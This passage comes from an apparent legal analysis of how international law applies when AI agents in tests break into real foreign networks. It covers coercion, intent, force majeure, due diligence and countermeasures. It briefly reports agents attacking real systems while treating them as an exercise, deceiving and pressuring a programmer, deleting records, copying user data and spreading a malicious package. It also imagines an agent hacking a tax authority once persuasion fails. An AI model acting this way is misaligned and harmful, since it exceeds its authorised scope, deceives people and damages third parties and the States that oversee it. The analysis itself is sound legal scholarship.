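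The disagreement would matter for an unforeseeable accident, but it matters much less for intrusions like those of 2026, because it is foreseeable that an agent with orders to attack and internet access might attack systems online.

### Coercion and free choice

Whether an act violates the principle of non-intervention depends partly on its purpose. According to the International Court of Justice in *Nicaragua*, a prohibited intervention must concern matters that the other State may decide freely (its *domaine réservé*) and must use coercion.

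The Court's examples of matters a State may decide freely were its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Schmitt adds elections, language policy and the handling of crises. This category is broader than the inherently governmental functions that matter for sovereignty. University teaching is not inherently governmental, since private universities do it in many countries, but each State is free to decide how to regulate those universities. Matters that international law already governs fall outside the category. Human rights law limits what speech a State may block online, so a foreign agent that disrupted a State's blocking of lawful speech would not be intervening, although it might violate that State's sovereignty.

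The Dutch government describes coercion as compelling a State to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. Schmitt holds that an operation is coercive only if it leaves the State without an option that a reasonable government would consider viable. Spreading false stories before an election may influence voters but leaves them able to choose, whereas altering the vote count takes that choice away.

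An operation can attack one system to coerce a State about something else. Schmitt imagines a State secretly using ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, against another country's only international port. This is not intervention if the attacker only wants the ransom, but it is if the attacker wants to leave the country no choice but to ship goods through the attacker's own logistics network.

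Schmitt and Haataja conclude that the rule implicitly requires intent, because the damage to the port could be identical in both cases. The *Tallinn Manual* also requires intent, and adds that an attempt to coerce can be unlawful even if it fails.

An agent that strays while pursuing a narrow task will therefore seldom coerce a State. The agents in the 2026 tests were looking for flags, passwords and files, and nobody had launched them to change a government's policy. One of the AI Security Institute's agents did apply pressure, but to a programmer deciding whether to accept a change to a software project.

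Even serious public harm may not be enough without an intent to coerce. In another of Schmitt's examples, a State steals vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories have to shut down temporarily to check their data. The theft delays the vaccine and so affects the country's pandemic response, which is a matter for its own government. But if the State wanted only the research, it did not intend to coerce anyone.

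### An agent that might coerce

The danger is greater when the agent's task is to change what another government does. Suppose State A's trade ministry tells an agent to stop State B's new tax on streaming services from taking effect on 1 January. The officials expect research, draft letters and a list of sympathetic legislators. The agent sends the letters, but they have no effect. It then breaks into the network of B's tax authority and disables the website where companies must register, so B cannot collect a tax that its parliament has approved.

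B has lost control of a decision about its own taxes. A's officials wanted B to drop the tax, but trying to persuade another government is ordinary diplomacy. They would say that they never meant to go beyond persuasion and take control of the decision.

That is a good answer if the break-in took them by surprise. It is much weaker if earlier runs had shown that the agent almost always attacked when persuasion failed. Lawyers call it "oblique intent" when someone acts knowing that a result is virtually certain, even without wanting it. Buchan mentions the idea in connection with force, and it could apply here too. The answer fails if the officials discover in December that the website is down and keep it down until B gives up the tax, because they are then coercing B deliberately.

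### Britain's broader reading

Braverman argued that coercion includes more than forcing a State into a particular act or omission. In her view, an operation is coercive if it deprives a State of its "freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely, even if nobody can identify a specific decision that the operation forced or prevented. Her examples included shutting down hospital computers, cutting power to homes and banks, and disrupting the systems a State uses to set monetary policy. The operation's overall scale and effect also count. Australia also defines coercion in terms of a State's ability to control matters of an inherently sovereign nature.

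Britain has a particular reason to want a broad definition. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, Braverman worried that rejecting sovereignty as a rule would leave the country exposed to a range of malicious operations.

The broader definition still leaves Britain with little legal protection against accidents. If a foreign government's agent unintentionally shut down a British hospital's computers, Britain could not complain that this violated its sovereignty, because it says that international law has no rule against such violations. If non-intervention requires intent, Britain could not rely on that rule either. The shutdown would then be lawful in Britain's own view, unless the harm amounted to force or the foreign government had breached some other obligation.

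Britain could try to close this gap by arguing that a State's loss of control is enough for coercion, whatever the intruder wanted. A minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts came close to this by defining coercion by its effect on the State's control. But Braverman's examples are covert operations that "coercively" restrict or interfere with something, and she did not suggest that a State could coerce another by accident. Christian Henderson, whom Buchan quotes, thinks that "unintentional coercion" would be "something of a misnomer".

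The better reading is that Braverman broadened the kinds of loss that count as coercion but kept the requirement of intent. Her definition would still help against deliberate attacks, since a State that blacked out a city on purpose could not escape the rule merely by making no demands.

### Whose intention counts?

The Commission's commentary refers to the intention or knowledge of "relevant State organs or agents", where "agents" means those who act for the State, not software. When an AI agent has chosen the target, it is less obvious whose intention should count.

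The first place to look for intent is the official who launched the agent. Haataja points out that people set an autonomous system's goal in advance, even if the system works out the steps. If A's official told the agent to stop B's tax by any means, it would hardly matter that the official had never heard of the registration website.

The body that set the agent's limits may know more about its methods. Perhaps a technical committee approved the agent for use across A's government, knowing that it tended to attack systems when it got stuck, but not knowing what the trade ministry wanted it for. The ministry's official knew the purpose but not the tendency. The Articles do not settle whether a State intends something when no single official has all the necessary knowledge but several officials together do. Combining their knowledge would stop governments from avoiding responsibility by dividing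 up the work. But neither the committee nor the official aimed to coerce B, and combining what they knew does not create that aim. B's complaint is really that A was careless, which the rule of non-intervention does not prohibit.

It is also possible that no one had the necessary intention. The agent's log might contain a sentence about forcing B to abandon the tax, but Schmitt stresses that autonomous systems are not independent actors in the legal system. The sentence would matter if an official had read it and let the agent continue.

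Another problem arises if State A launches an agent to coerce State B but the agent disables State C's tax system instead. Buchan describes three possible versions of an intent requirement for force: an intention to hit a particular target, to use force against a particular State, or to use force at all. The second fits non-intervention best, because the rule protects each State's own choices and A was not trying to influence C's. C would have a stronger claim that A violated its sovereignty.

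Marques argues that AI systems are so opaque that international law should rely less on intention and more on effects, causation and foreseeability. This is persuasive for force and sovereignty, but applying it to non-intervention would change the rule. Unlawful intervention requires coercion, and a thief and a blackmailer can do the same damage to a port even though only the blackmailer intends to coerce anyone.

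### Could a State plead an honest mistake?

If a State argues in its defence that it believed the target was simulated, what matters is what the people acting for the State believed, not what the model did. In several of the 2026 incidents, the models' written reasoning treated real systems as part of an exercise. AISI found the evidence on this mixed and could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

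AISI's staff could not have believed that real systems were out of reach, because they had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. They could say only that they expected the agents to use the connection to download tools. AISI has admitted that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The admission supports the view that the mistake was honest, but makes it harder to call it reasonable.

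A ministry would have a better case if a contractor had assured it that the test network was sealed and the ministry had checked. Its mistake would then defeat a claim of unlawful intervention, since officials who think an election server is a replica are not trying to deprive anyone of a vote. Schmitt thinks that even a reasonable mistake does not excuse a violation of sovereignty, because that rule does not require intent.

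Most of the legal argument about mistakes concerns the use of force, and the authorities disagree. The *Tallinn Manual* experts would excuse a State that reasonably but wrongly believed it had to defend itself, although the International Court seemed to take the opposite view in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. According to the Commission, a State that misjudges the situation takes countermeasures "at its peril". Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, but some would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake there too.

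Buchan examines what States have said after such mistakes:

- In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after identifying it as a fighter jet. Iran did not believe this was a mistake, but argued that gross negligence would have made it inexcusable anyway.
- Nigeria told the International Court that, if the Bakassi Peninsula belonged to Cameroon, sending troops there had been a "reasonable mistake". The Court found that the territory was Cameroon's but did not decide whether Nigeria had broken the ban on force.
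- In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China called this a gross violation of its sovereignty and said it was unlawful "whether deliberate or not".

Buchan concludes that a State can breach the ban on force without intention or negligence, though he acknowledges that most writers on the subject disagree.

A State could argue that a strict rule makes sense for missiles, troops and bombs, where lives are at stake, but that an agent that copies a file from the wrong network and does no harm deserves more tolerance. However, the *Tallinn Manual* experts were lenient about mistakes in self-defence because a State that hesitates under attack may suffer terrible harm. A government can usually postpone a test or a spying operation for a day while someone checks the network, so it has less excuse for getting the facts wrong.

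### Force majeure

A State might instead argue that events left it no way to comply. Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses a breach caused by force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the State's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The classic example is bad weather that drives an aircraft into foreign airspace.

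An agent that accidentally enters a foreign network may look similar, but the State could almost always have complied by closing the connection or not starting the run. Testing the agent offline might have been inconvenient or given less realistic results, but neither problem makes compliance impossible.

Article 23 also bars a State from relying on force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it assumed the risk. Under the Commission's commentary, merely contributing to the situation does not trigger the conduct exclusion, so a State that acted in good faith may still have the defence if only hindsight reveals what it should have done differently. A small configuration error would not automatically defeat the defence, but deciding to give an attacking agent open internet access very probably would.

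The AISI test shows how hard the plea would be to win. AISI's staff chose the permissive conditions deliberately, so there is a strong argument that they assumed the risk. The danger was also known, because OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion four days before AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July 2026. AISI could fairly say that it had not expected agents to invent people and deceive a programmer, but it would struggle to say that nobody could have foreseen an attack on a real organisation.

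The plea would be more plausible if a hostile intruder had found an unprecedented way to connect a well-guarded test network to the internet just before a run. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether the State would have to compensate the victim for its material losses.

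## Must a State prevent harm by agents launched from its territory?

Private companies ran nearly all of the agents that broke into outside networks during tests in 2026. These companies' intrusions were not acts of any State, so an affected State cannot complain that the host State violated its sovereignty or intervened in its affairs. It can still complain that the host State should have stopped the company under the duty of due diligence, which requires a State to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other States from its territory.

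### Where the duty comes from

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania knew about the minefield and warned nobody. The duty to warn rested partly on every State's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another State's rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) finds two conditions in the judgment. The State must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it.

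In 1872 arbitrators found Britain liable to the United States over the *Alabama*, a warship that a private English shipyard had built for the Confederacy and that attacked American merchant ships. The case is probably the closest early parallel to a laboratory whose agent escapes its control, but its value as a precedent is limited because the two countries had agreed on a standard of diligence by treaty. Jack Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, adds that other States never accepted the arbitrators' view of what diligence required. In the *Trail Smelter* case of 1941, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, the tribunal held that no State may let its territory be used to cause significant injury in another.

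In 2015, a UN group of government experts applied the principle to cyberspace. Under the voluntary norm it recommended, a State should not let anyone use its territory for computer operations that it knows to be internationally wrongful acts. A later group explained in 2021 that a State has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or has been notified of it in good faith. The State should then take all appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop it, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

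The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* goes further and treats the duty as binding, a view its experts held unanimously. Under Rule 6, a State must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, for operations that affect other States' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the State to take all feasible measures to end such an operation. An affected State would therefore have to show that the operation used the host State's territory, infringed a right and caused serious harm, and that the host State knew of it and failed to take feasible steps.

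### Which governments accept it

CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page of the Cyber Law Toolkit, collects statements by more than twenty governments and the African Union. The table compares some of these statements with the joint position in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024).

| State or group | Binding in cyberspace? | Is it enough that the State should have known? | Must it act before an operation begins? |
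|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Yes | Unclear; it must "prevent or halt" acts it knows or should know about |
| European Union (2024) | Yes | Yes | Unclear; no duty to monitor everything |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | Yes, in principle | Yes, against an identifiable risk |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through basic protective measures |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | Yes | No general duty |
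| Canada (2022) | Undecided | Unclear | Only if the operation is imminent |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not convinced | No | No |
| United States (2021) | No general duty | Refers only to notice | Not stated |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No | Not stated | Not stated |

The African and European positions together cover 82 members. Japan and Switzerland also accept the duty as binding. China uses mandatory language too, but applies it to activities that undermine "national security or interests". Interests are much broader than rights, and a government could easily claim that foreign criticism undermines its interests.

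Britain argues that States would not have called the 2015 norm non-binding if they had already accepted a customary rule. Israel adds that the duty developed mainly in environmental law, where a government controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Singapore has taken no side and wants more clarity on the threshold, the degree of knowledge and the measures required. Canada also treats the norm as voluntary for now, but does not think the UN's wording rules out a binding rule and says it is still studying the question.

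The United States has not found the State practice and *opinio juris* that would support a general duty to prevent harm from a State's territory. It nevertheless believes that a State which receives notice of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity", but it does not explain the legal basis for this requirement.

Kenny makes the fullest case against a binding duty. He argues that the International Court first identifies a specific rule, such as one in a treaty on a shared river, and then asks how much care that rule requires. It has never, he says, treated due diligence as a free-standing obligation. On his reading, Albania's duty in *Corfu Channel* came from the right of ships to pass through its waters. He also points out that in the Bosnian genocide case the Court warned against carrying a duty to prevent from one treaty to another. Ridings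 (2026) reports in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* that scholars have moved toward this view over recent decades, from seeing due diligence as an obligation in itself to seeing it as a standard of conduct attached to another obligation.

That does not prove Kenny right, because the standard could attach to the obligation to respect other States' rights. The Court described that obligation as "every State's" and did not limit it to the sea. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, object to the "all-or-nothing" framing of the debate, in which either a special cyber rule exists or States owe each other no care at all. They describe a patchwork of protective duties in existing international law, which would apply to computer networks even if States never agreed on a new rule.

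Kenny's count of States is also out of date. He wrote before the African Union and the EU adopted their positions, and the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, says over 100 States have now published views on international law in cyberspace, alone or in groups. But States have not reached agreement at the UN. In the last stage of the UN working group, the EU, Switzerland and Canada complained that the draft report did not adequately reflect the discussions on due diligence, according to Digital Watch. The International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025 with Ridings as its special rapporteur, and the United Nations' *Due diligence in international law* lists the work as in progress.

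So the binding view has more support than its rival, though mostly in statements rather than practice. The larger difficulty for an affected State is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. Even if a customary rule forms, the United States could claim an exemption if it objected persistently while the rule was forming. An affected State would do better to hold the United States to its own view by notifying it as early as possible.

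### Does the duty cover purely private acts?

The experts of 2021 expressly included non-State actors in the 2015 norm, so they can hardly have meant it to be read literally. Read that way, the norm would not cover a company's agent, because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which only States can commit. The Netherlands and Norway say it makes no difference whether a State or a private person is behind the operation, and Switzerland considers the duty especially relevant to private hackers. The *Tallinn Manual* also includes private operations that have serious consequences.

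A company owes no duty to respect another State's sovereignty, so the test is whether the host State would have infringed the other State's rights if it had done the same thing itself. The answer depends on which view of sovereignty one takes. Suppose a laboratory's agent guesses a password and copies files from a foreign rail company, leaving its systems working. For the African Union, unauthorised access by a State would have infringed the affected State's sovereignty, so the host State may have to act. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the same copying by a State would probably have infringed no right, so the host State could ignore it.

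Britain recognises no rule of sovereignty that the agent could have infringed. The ban on intervention would not apply either, because a laboratory whose agent strays does not intend to coerce anyone. If Britain accepted a duty of due diligence but kept its view of sovereignty, the duty would cover very few accidents that fall short of a use of force.

The harm must also be serious. The Netherlands, Norway and Romania require serious adverse consequences, and Denmark excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions". The harm need not be physical. The Czech Republic gives interference with critical infrastructure and with hospitals as examples. The African Union does not mention a threshold in its statement on due diligence.

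Few of the known intrusions of 2026 would reach this level. Google's Gemini reportedly entered three companies' systems and took nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records and copied user data, which harmed the company concerned, but the Dutch test is whether the State suffered. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package is more worrying because it ran on 15 systems that nobody had chosen. If one of them had controlled a hospital's admissions, the harm could easily have been serious.

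Costa Rica recognises a second duty, to take appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, even if the activity causing it is lawful and infringes no right of the other State. This duty would fit accidents better. The idea comes from environmental law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover only harm through physical consequences, but Costa Rica extends the duty to non-physical harm through computer networks. An affected State would then not need to argue about sovereignty, but few governments have gone so far.

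Human rights law offers another basis for a duty to prevent harm when lives are in danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a State must address threats to life that arise on its territory and appear in another State, including threats from AI development. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that States can be responsible for significant damage abroad caused by activities in their territory. The argument would apply if an agent disabled an ambulance service, but not if a company lost its source code.

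### When did the host State know?

A State has actual knowledge when an official has seen the intrusion or someone has reported it. It has constructive knowledge when it should have known. Norway asks whether a State would have become aware of the operation in the normal course of events, which is more likely with well-known malware than with sophisticated new code. In 2020 New Zealand took the position that the duty, even if it were binding, would require actual knowledge.

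In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice refused to infer from Albania's control of its waters alone that it knew of the mines. But the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where direct evidence might be found. An affected State could ask to rely on circumstantial evidence for the same reason when the agent's logs are on a company's servers in the host State.

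In the OpenAI intrusion, an American model hacked an American company, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted. The United States owes its international duty of due diligence to other States, not to Hugging Face, so that duty could apply only if the agents harmed systems or accounts abroad. The locations of the affected systems are not public.

Even if some were abroad, the public record shows no moment when the US government both knew that the operation was coming from American territory and could still have stopped it. HSF Kramer recounts that when Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had told law enforcement, three days had passed since the last recorded action, and the company still could not identify the attacker.

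OpenAI's staff had received alerts about the agents' behaviour before the intrusion. But a private company's knowledge is not attributed to the State, for the same reason that its conduct is not. The position would be different if OpenAI had sent those alerts to a regulator.

This gives governments a reason not to make laboratories report near misses, since the reports may oblige them to act and without them they can plead ignorance. Holding States to what they should have known (constructive knowledge) is supposed to prevent this. Austria measures a State against an average "good government" that is mindful of its obligations, and expects the standard to change with technology and new assessments of risk. Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) similarly argued in the International Law Commission's debate that technological capability raises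 the threshold of what a State should know.

### Do the disclosures make the next incident foreseeable?

By the autumn of 2026, no government with a major AI laboratory could say it had never thought of such an accident. More than a dozen US state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Under the rules of attribution, those attorneys general are organs of the United States, so what they learn in office is hard to separate from what the country knows.

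Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that more incidents could make it easier to argue in American negligence cases that a later breach was foreseeable. That argument may be harder to make in international law, because Albania knew about particular mines in a particular channel, while knowing that test agents sometimes escape is much closer to knowing about a general risk.

The disclosures alone probably do not give a host State knowledge of the next operation. But if officials learned that a particular laboratory was about to run attacking agents, without their usual safeguards, on a network whose isolation nobody had checked, a government that did nothing could not claim to be surprised by the result. Even without such specific knowledge, the disclosures make it harder for a State to defend having no rules for such tests, if its duty includes prevention.

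### Stopping an operation or preventing one

On the narrower view, the duty begins only when an operation is already under way. The *Tallinn Manual* experts rejected a general duty of prevention, and Norway says there is no legal basis for one. Canada would extend the duty to operations that are "temporally imminent". Austria gives an example of the clearest kind of breach, in which State B traces a ransomware attack on its foreign ministry to a gang in State A and notifies A, which refuses to investigate.

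Ireland goes further, saying that a State aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction "intend to conduct" potentially harmful cyber activities must take reasonable steps to prevent them or reduce their effects. The word "intend" makes this standard hard to apply to a laboratory, which intends to run a test and not to attack strangers. Ireland was plainly thinking of hackers. Its reasoning could extend to a laboratory that knowingly runs a dangerous test, but Ireland does not quite say so, and it observes that States lack a shared understanding of how far the duty of prevention extends.

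Some States expect preparation even without a specific warning. Austria holds that States must have a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity. Costa Rica's examples of diligent behaviour include cybercrime laws, an emergency response team and a contact point for other countries. But it would find a breach only once harm has occurred, so another State could not sue over lax regulation alone.

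Whether a State must prevent harmful operations or only stop them matters much more when agents carry them out. OpenAI's agents were active for about four and a half days, and Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour. Anthropic notified its victims weeks or months after the intrusions. If a host State has no duty until a foreign government notifies it, the agent will usually have finished before the duty begins. A duty to stop operations still helps against a laboratory that keeps repeating a faulty test, or an agent that runs for months.

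Just Security takes the broader view that international law "arguably" requires States to try to prevent or mitigate harm from agents, whether it results from misuse or malfunction. The word "arguably" is appropriate because the speed of agents does not show that States have accepted this duty, though it is a good reason for them to do so.

### What would be reasonable for a laboratory's host State?

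A host State that took reasonable steps has met its duty of due diligence even if the agent got out. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on how much influence the State has over the people involved, a factor that Japan emphasises. For AI agents, Israel's comparison with a power plant weakens its own conclusion. Unlike hackers, who are numerous and hidden, a major AI laboratory is a large company with a known address, and its government can inspect it much as it would inspect a plant.

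The strictest step would be to require a licence. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities, the State of origin should require prior authorisation for activities within their scope. Licensing every agent would be unreasonable, because people run millions of them for tasks such as booking flights and writing software. But requiring a permit only for tests in which a powerful model attacks computers without its usual safeguards would affect few companies. Most States would probably still see such a requirement as a policy choice rather than an existing legal obligation.

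Testing rules are easier to defend as a minimum. A State could require laboratories to verify that a supposedly closed network is closed, and to monitor the test live if it is not. Just Security recommends testing before and after release, systems to detect failures, and limits on what agents can do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring this. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lawyers could dispute whether a test that escapes into the real world counts as testing in real-world conditions.

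Csernatoni and Pawlak identify further gaps. The AI Act has no separate category for agents and excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's Cybersecurity Package of 2026 focuses on insecure components, foreign suppliers and outside attackers. Neither offers much guidance on how to monitor an agent while it works or restrict it when its behaviour changes.

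The United States relies more on companies' own policies and on individual states. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but, as enacted, its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. That category would not cover an agent that copied a foreign ministry's entire archive. Senator Blunt Rochester's call for federal rules on such tests suggests that federal law required little when the incidents occurred. Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute has considerable expertise but cannot make a private laboratory submit to a test.

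Incident reporting would do the most to solve the problem of knowledge. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, although a quiet intrusion may not count as serious. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it searched its old test runs in July, so a rule requiring reports within a day would not have led it to report them in April. For reporting to work, laboratories would also have to review their logs.

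Once a State knows of the harm, its power to halt the agent matters. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, a US export-control directive in early July 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively disabled them for every customer. The directive concerned who could use the models, so it would not have stopped American staff from running an internal test. But it makes it difficult for the US government to claim that it has no means of restraining a laboratory. Britain stopped the AI Security Institute's runs within an hour of noticing the problem because a government body was operating them. Making a private company stop might have taken far longer.

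### Servers in a third State

A laboratory in State A may rent servers in State C and run an agent there that breaks into a network in State B. Both A and C could owe B a duty to prevent the harm. Ireland holds that the duty covers operations conducted from a State's territory or "by persons within its jurisdiction", which would bind A because the laboratory's staff are there. Norway says it is irrelevant whether the person behind an operation is in the country or uses equipment there remotely, so on its view C's territory has been used too.

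A can order the company to end the run and keep its logs, while C can have the data centre disconnect the machine. The Netherlands says that if it were attacked through servers in another country, it could ask that country to shut them down even if nobody had established who was responsible. C need not have had any earlier connection with the laboratory to have a duty to act, but it must know of the operation, and it will seldom know before A or B tells it.

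Shutting down a server may not be reasonable if many other customers depend on it. OpenAI's agents took over an innocent third party's application on the cloud platform Modal. A careful server State would isolate that application and leave the rest of the platform running. Csernatoni and Pawlak also want authorities to have legal powers to cut hostile operators off from computing, hosting and payment services, which would help if the operator could otherwise rent another machine.

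### Open-weight models

The duty fits poorly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a company in State A publishes such a model and a stranger in State D runs it as an agent against State B, D is the host State. The model came from A's territory, but the intrusion did not. Most governments describe the duty as covering operations from or through a State's territory, and it is unclear whether publishing a file counts as such an operation.

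B could try to rely on Costa Rica's broader duty to prevent significant harm. It would then have to show that A should have foreseen harm from publication, even though a stranger decided to attack. B might be able to show this if testers had told A's government that the model could carry out whole intrusions alone and that users could easily remove its safeguards. The argument would be far-fetched for an ordinary model that thousands of companies use to write software.

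The timing also differs, because a government can make a laboratory stop an agent, but nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Any reasonable step in A would therefore have to come before publication, where the law is weakest. Restriction also hinders defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a Chinese open-source model offered a defensive solution in the Hugging Face incident. A government could reasonably weigh such uses when deciding whether to restrict publication.

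### Capacity, surveillance and vagueness

The duty could be unfair to poorer States, which may have no one able to trace an agent through a data centre. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats unequal national capacity to oversee AI as one reason cross-border harm will grow. Supporters of the duty reply that it already adjusts to capacity. The African Union requires only what is feasible with a State's means, and Canada would expect little of a State that could not detect an operation.

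That reply protects the poor host State but leaves the victim without a remedy, and operators may move to the States least able to police them. Oyarzábal suggests that international cooperation should help States meet duties they cannot meet alone. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on models of strict liability and pooled compensation used for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, which would pay victims without proof that anyone was careless. A compensation fund would need a new agreement, since due diligence does not require a State to cover all the harm its companies cause abroad.

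States could also use a duty to know what happens on their networks as an excuse to spy on everyone who uses them. The EU, Norway, Austria and Costa Rica all deny that due diligence requires general monitoring, and Austria adds that States may not use it to infringe human rights. The danger is smaller for laboratories, because the government can ask for records of the agent's actions and does not need to read the public's traffic. Those records may still contain customers' messages or trade secrets, so a reporting law should limit what officials can demand and how long they can keep it.

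The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to prevent such harm is vague. Governments disagree about what steps are "reasonable", how serious the harm must be and when ignorance is an excuse. Kenny thinks scholars who claim that a binding duty already exists are trying to fill what they see as dangerous gaps in the law. A vague duty also lets a powerful State accuse a weaker one of carelessness whenever it wants a reason to retaliate.

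Supporters can answer that domestic courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care, and that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date. Oyarzábal defends this flexibility but also wants the Commission to give States clear guidance. A clear minimum is easiest to state once a State has been notified of the harm. If State B sends State A credible evidence that a laboratory's agent is inside a hospital network, A can contact the laboratory, have the run stopped, preserve the logs and tell B what it has found. None of this requires mass surveillance or unusual technical skill. Even the United States says that a State must take reasonable steps after such notice.

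## What may an affected State do in response?

A State that finds a foreign AI agent in its hospitals' computers needs no legal justification to telephone the host State. It could also disable the server on which the agent runs, but doing this to a server abroad may be unlawful, so the State would need a recognised excuse. Which excuse it can use depends largely on who was behind the agent, and the State may not know that while the agent is still running.

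### Requests, protests and claims

The mildest response, and often the fastest, is to ask the host State to stop the agent. Making this request does not require accusing anyone, so the affected State can send it before knowing whether a ministry, a company or a gang is responsible. The request should identify the server and the times of the intrusion, and ask the host State to keep the logs. It also informs the host State of the intrusion, and any duty of due diligence depends on that knowledge.

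The host State may instead allow the affected State to act against the server. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's Articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an act is lawful towards a State that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. Permission to disconnect a server would therefore not cover copying its disks.

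An affected State can always protest, but it can claim reparation from the host State only if the host State broke an obligation of its own. In its notice of claim, the affected State may specify what the host State must do to end the breach and what reparation it wants. Compensation covers financial damage, including proven lost profits, and an apology may address harm that compensation does not cover.

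Under Article 39, the victim's negligence can reduce the claim, and a host State would surely raise it if an agent had used login details that someone left exposed online. Under Article 45, a State loses a claim if it acquiesces in the claim's lapse, so a government has reason to object promptly even when it expects nothing in return.

### Retorsion

Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no international obligation. The International Law Commission (2001) gives as examples embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contacts. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* cites American sanctions and removals of diplomats after the hack of Sony Pictures, which the United States attributed to North Korea, and the 2016 hack of the Democratic Party, which it attributed to Russia.

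Retorsion is lawful in itself, so a State that uses it need not prove that anyone committed a wrongful act. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* reports Norway's view that retorsion may be preferable to countermeasures when a State is unsure about attribution.

After an intrusion by a company's agent, the affected State could exclude the company from public contracts, refuse visas to its staff or block its agents on domestic networks. A complete ban on the company's services would be riskier, because it would no longer be retorsion if it broke a trade agreement. World Trade Organization (WTO) members also need authorisation before they retaliate for a breach of WTO rules.

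Kurosaki points out that sanctions and indictments impose consequences afterwards and do not protect the asset under attack. Some forms of retorsion do protect it. Stroppa's examples include slowing a malicious operation and watching it through a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders.

### Countermeasures

A wronged State may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, and these need not involve computers. If State A's agent deleted files from a ministry in State B, B might suspend an aviation agreement until A paid for the damage.

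The injured State must direct countermeasures at the State that committed the wrongful act, and must aim to make that State stop or provide reparation, not to punish it. It may still take them after the breach has ended if the responsible State refuses reparation, which matters when an agent finishes its work in an hour. The injured State must end them once the other State complies, and must suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

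Under Article 52, the injured State first calls on the other to comply, then notifies it of the decision to take countermeasures and offers to negotiate. In an urgent case it may act without that notification. The Commission's examples of urgent measures include a temporary freeze on assets that the other State could quickly withdraw. Article 52 makes no such exception for the initial call, but several governments want more freedom online. Israel argues that advance warning would let the other side thwart the measure, and the UK government holds that States are not always legally obliged to make even the initial call. Austria and the Netherlands take positions closer to Article 52.

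A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the rights at stake as well as the money lost. In a dispute arbitrated in 1978, France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States had responded with a measure against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the American measure, although it was harsher, partly because the dispute involved a principle important to American aviation policy as a whole. The International Court was stricter in 1997, when it ruled on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube after Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project on the river. It found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. By the same reasoning, a State could hardly justify shutting down another country's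 main cloud provider because one agent had copied some files.

Article 50 rules out force, violations of fundamental human rights and interference with diplomatic archives. The injured State must also, as far as possible, choose measures it can undo. Cutting a server's connection fits that requirement better than wiping its disks, although Denmark says the precise meaning of reversibility online is unclear. A countermeasure excuses the injured State only towards the State that wronged it. It does not excuse disabling machines in a third country if doing so breaches that country's rights.

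Brazil doubts that all of this is settled law. It says the Commission's provisions on countermeasures went beyond existing custom, and recalls other States' concern that inequality between States makes abuse likely.

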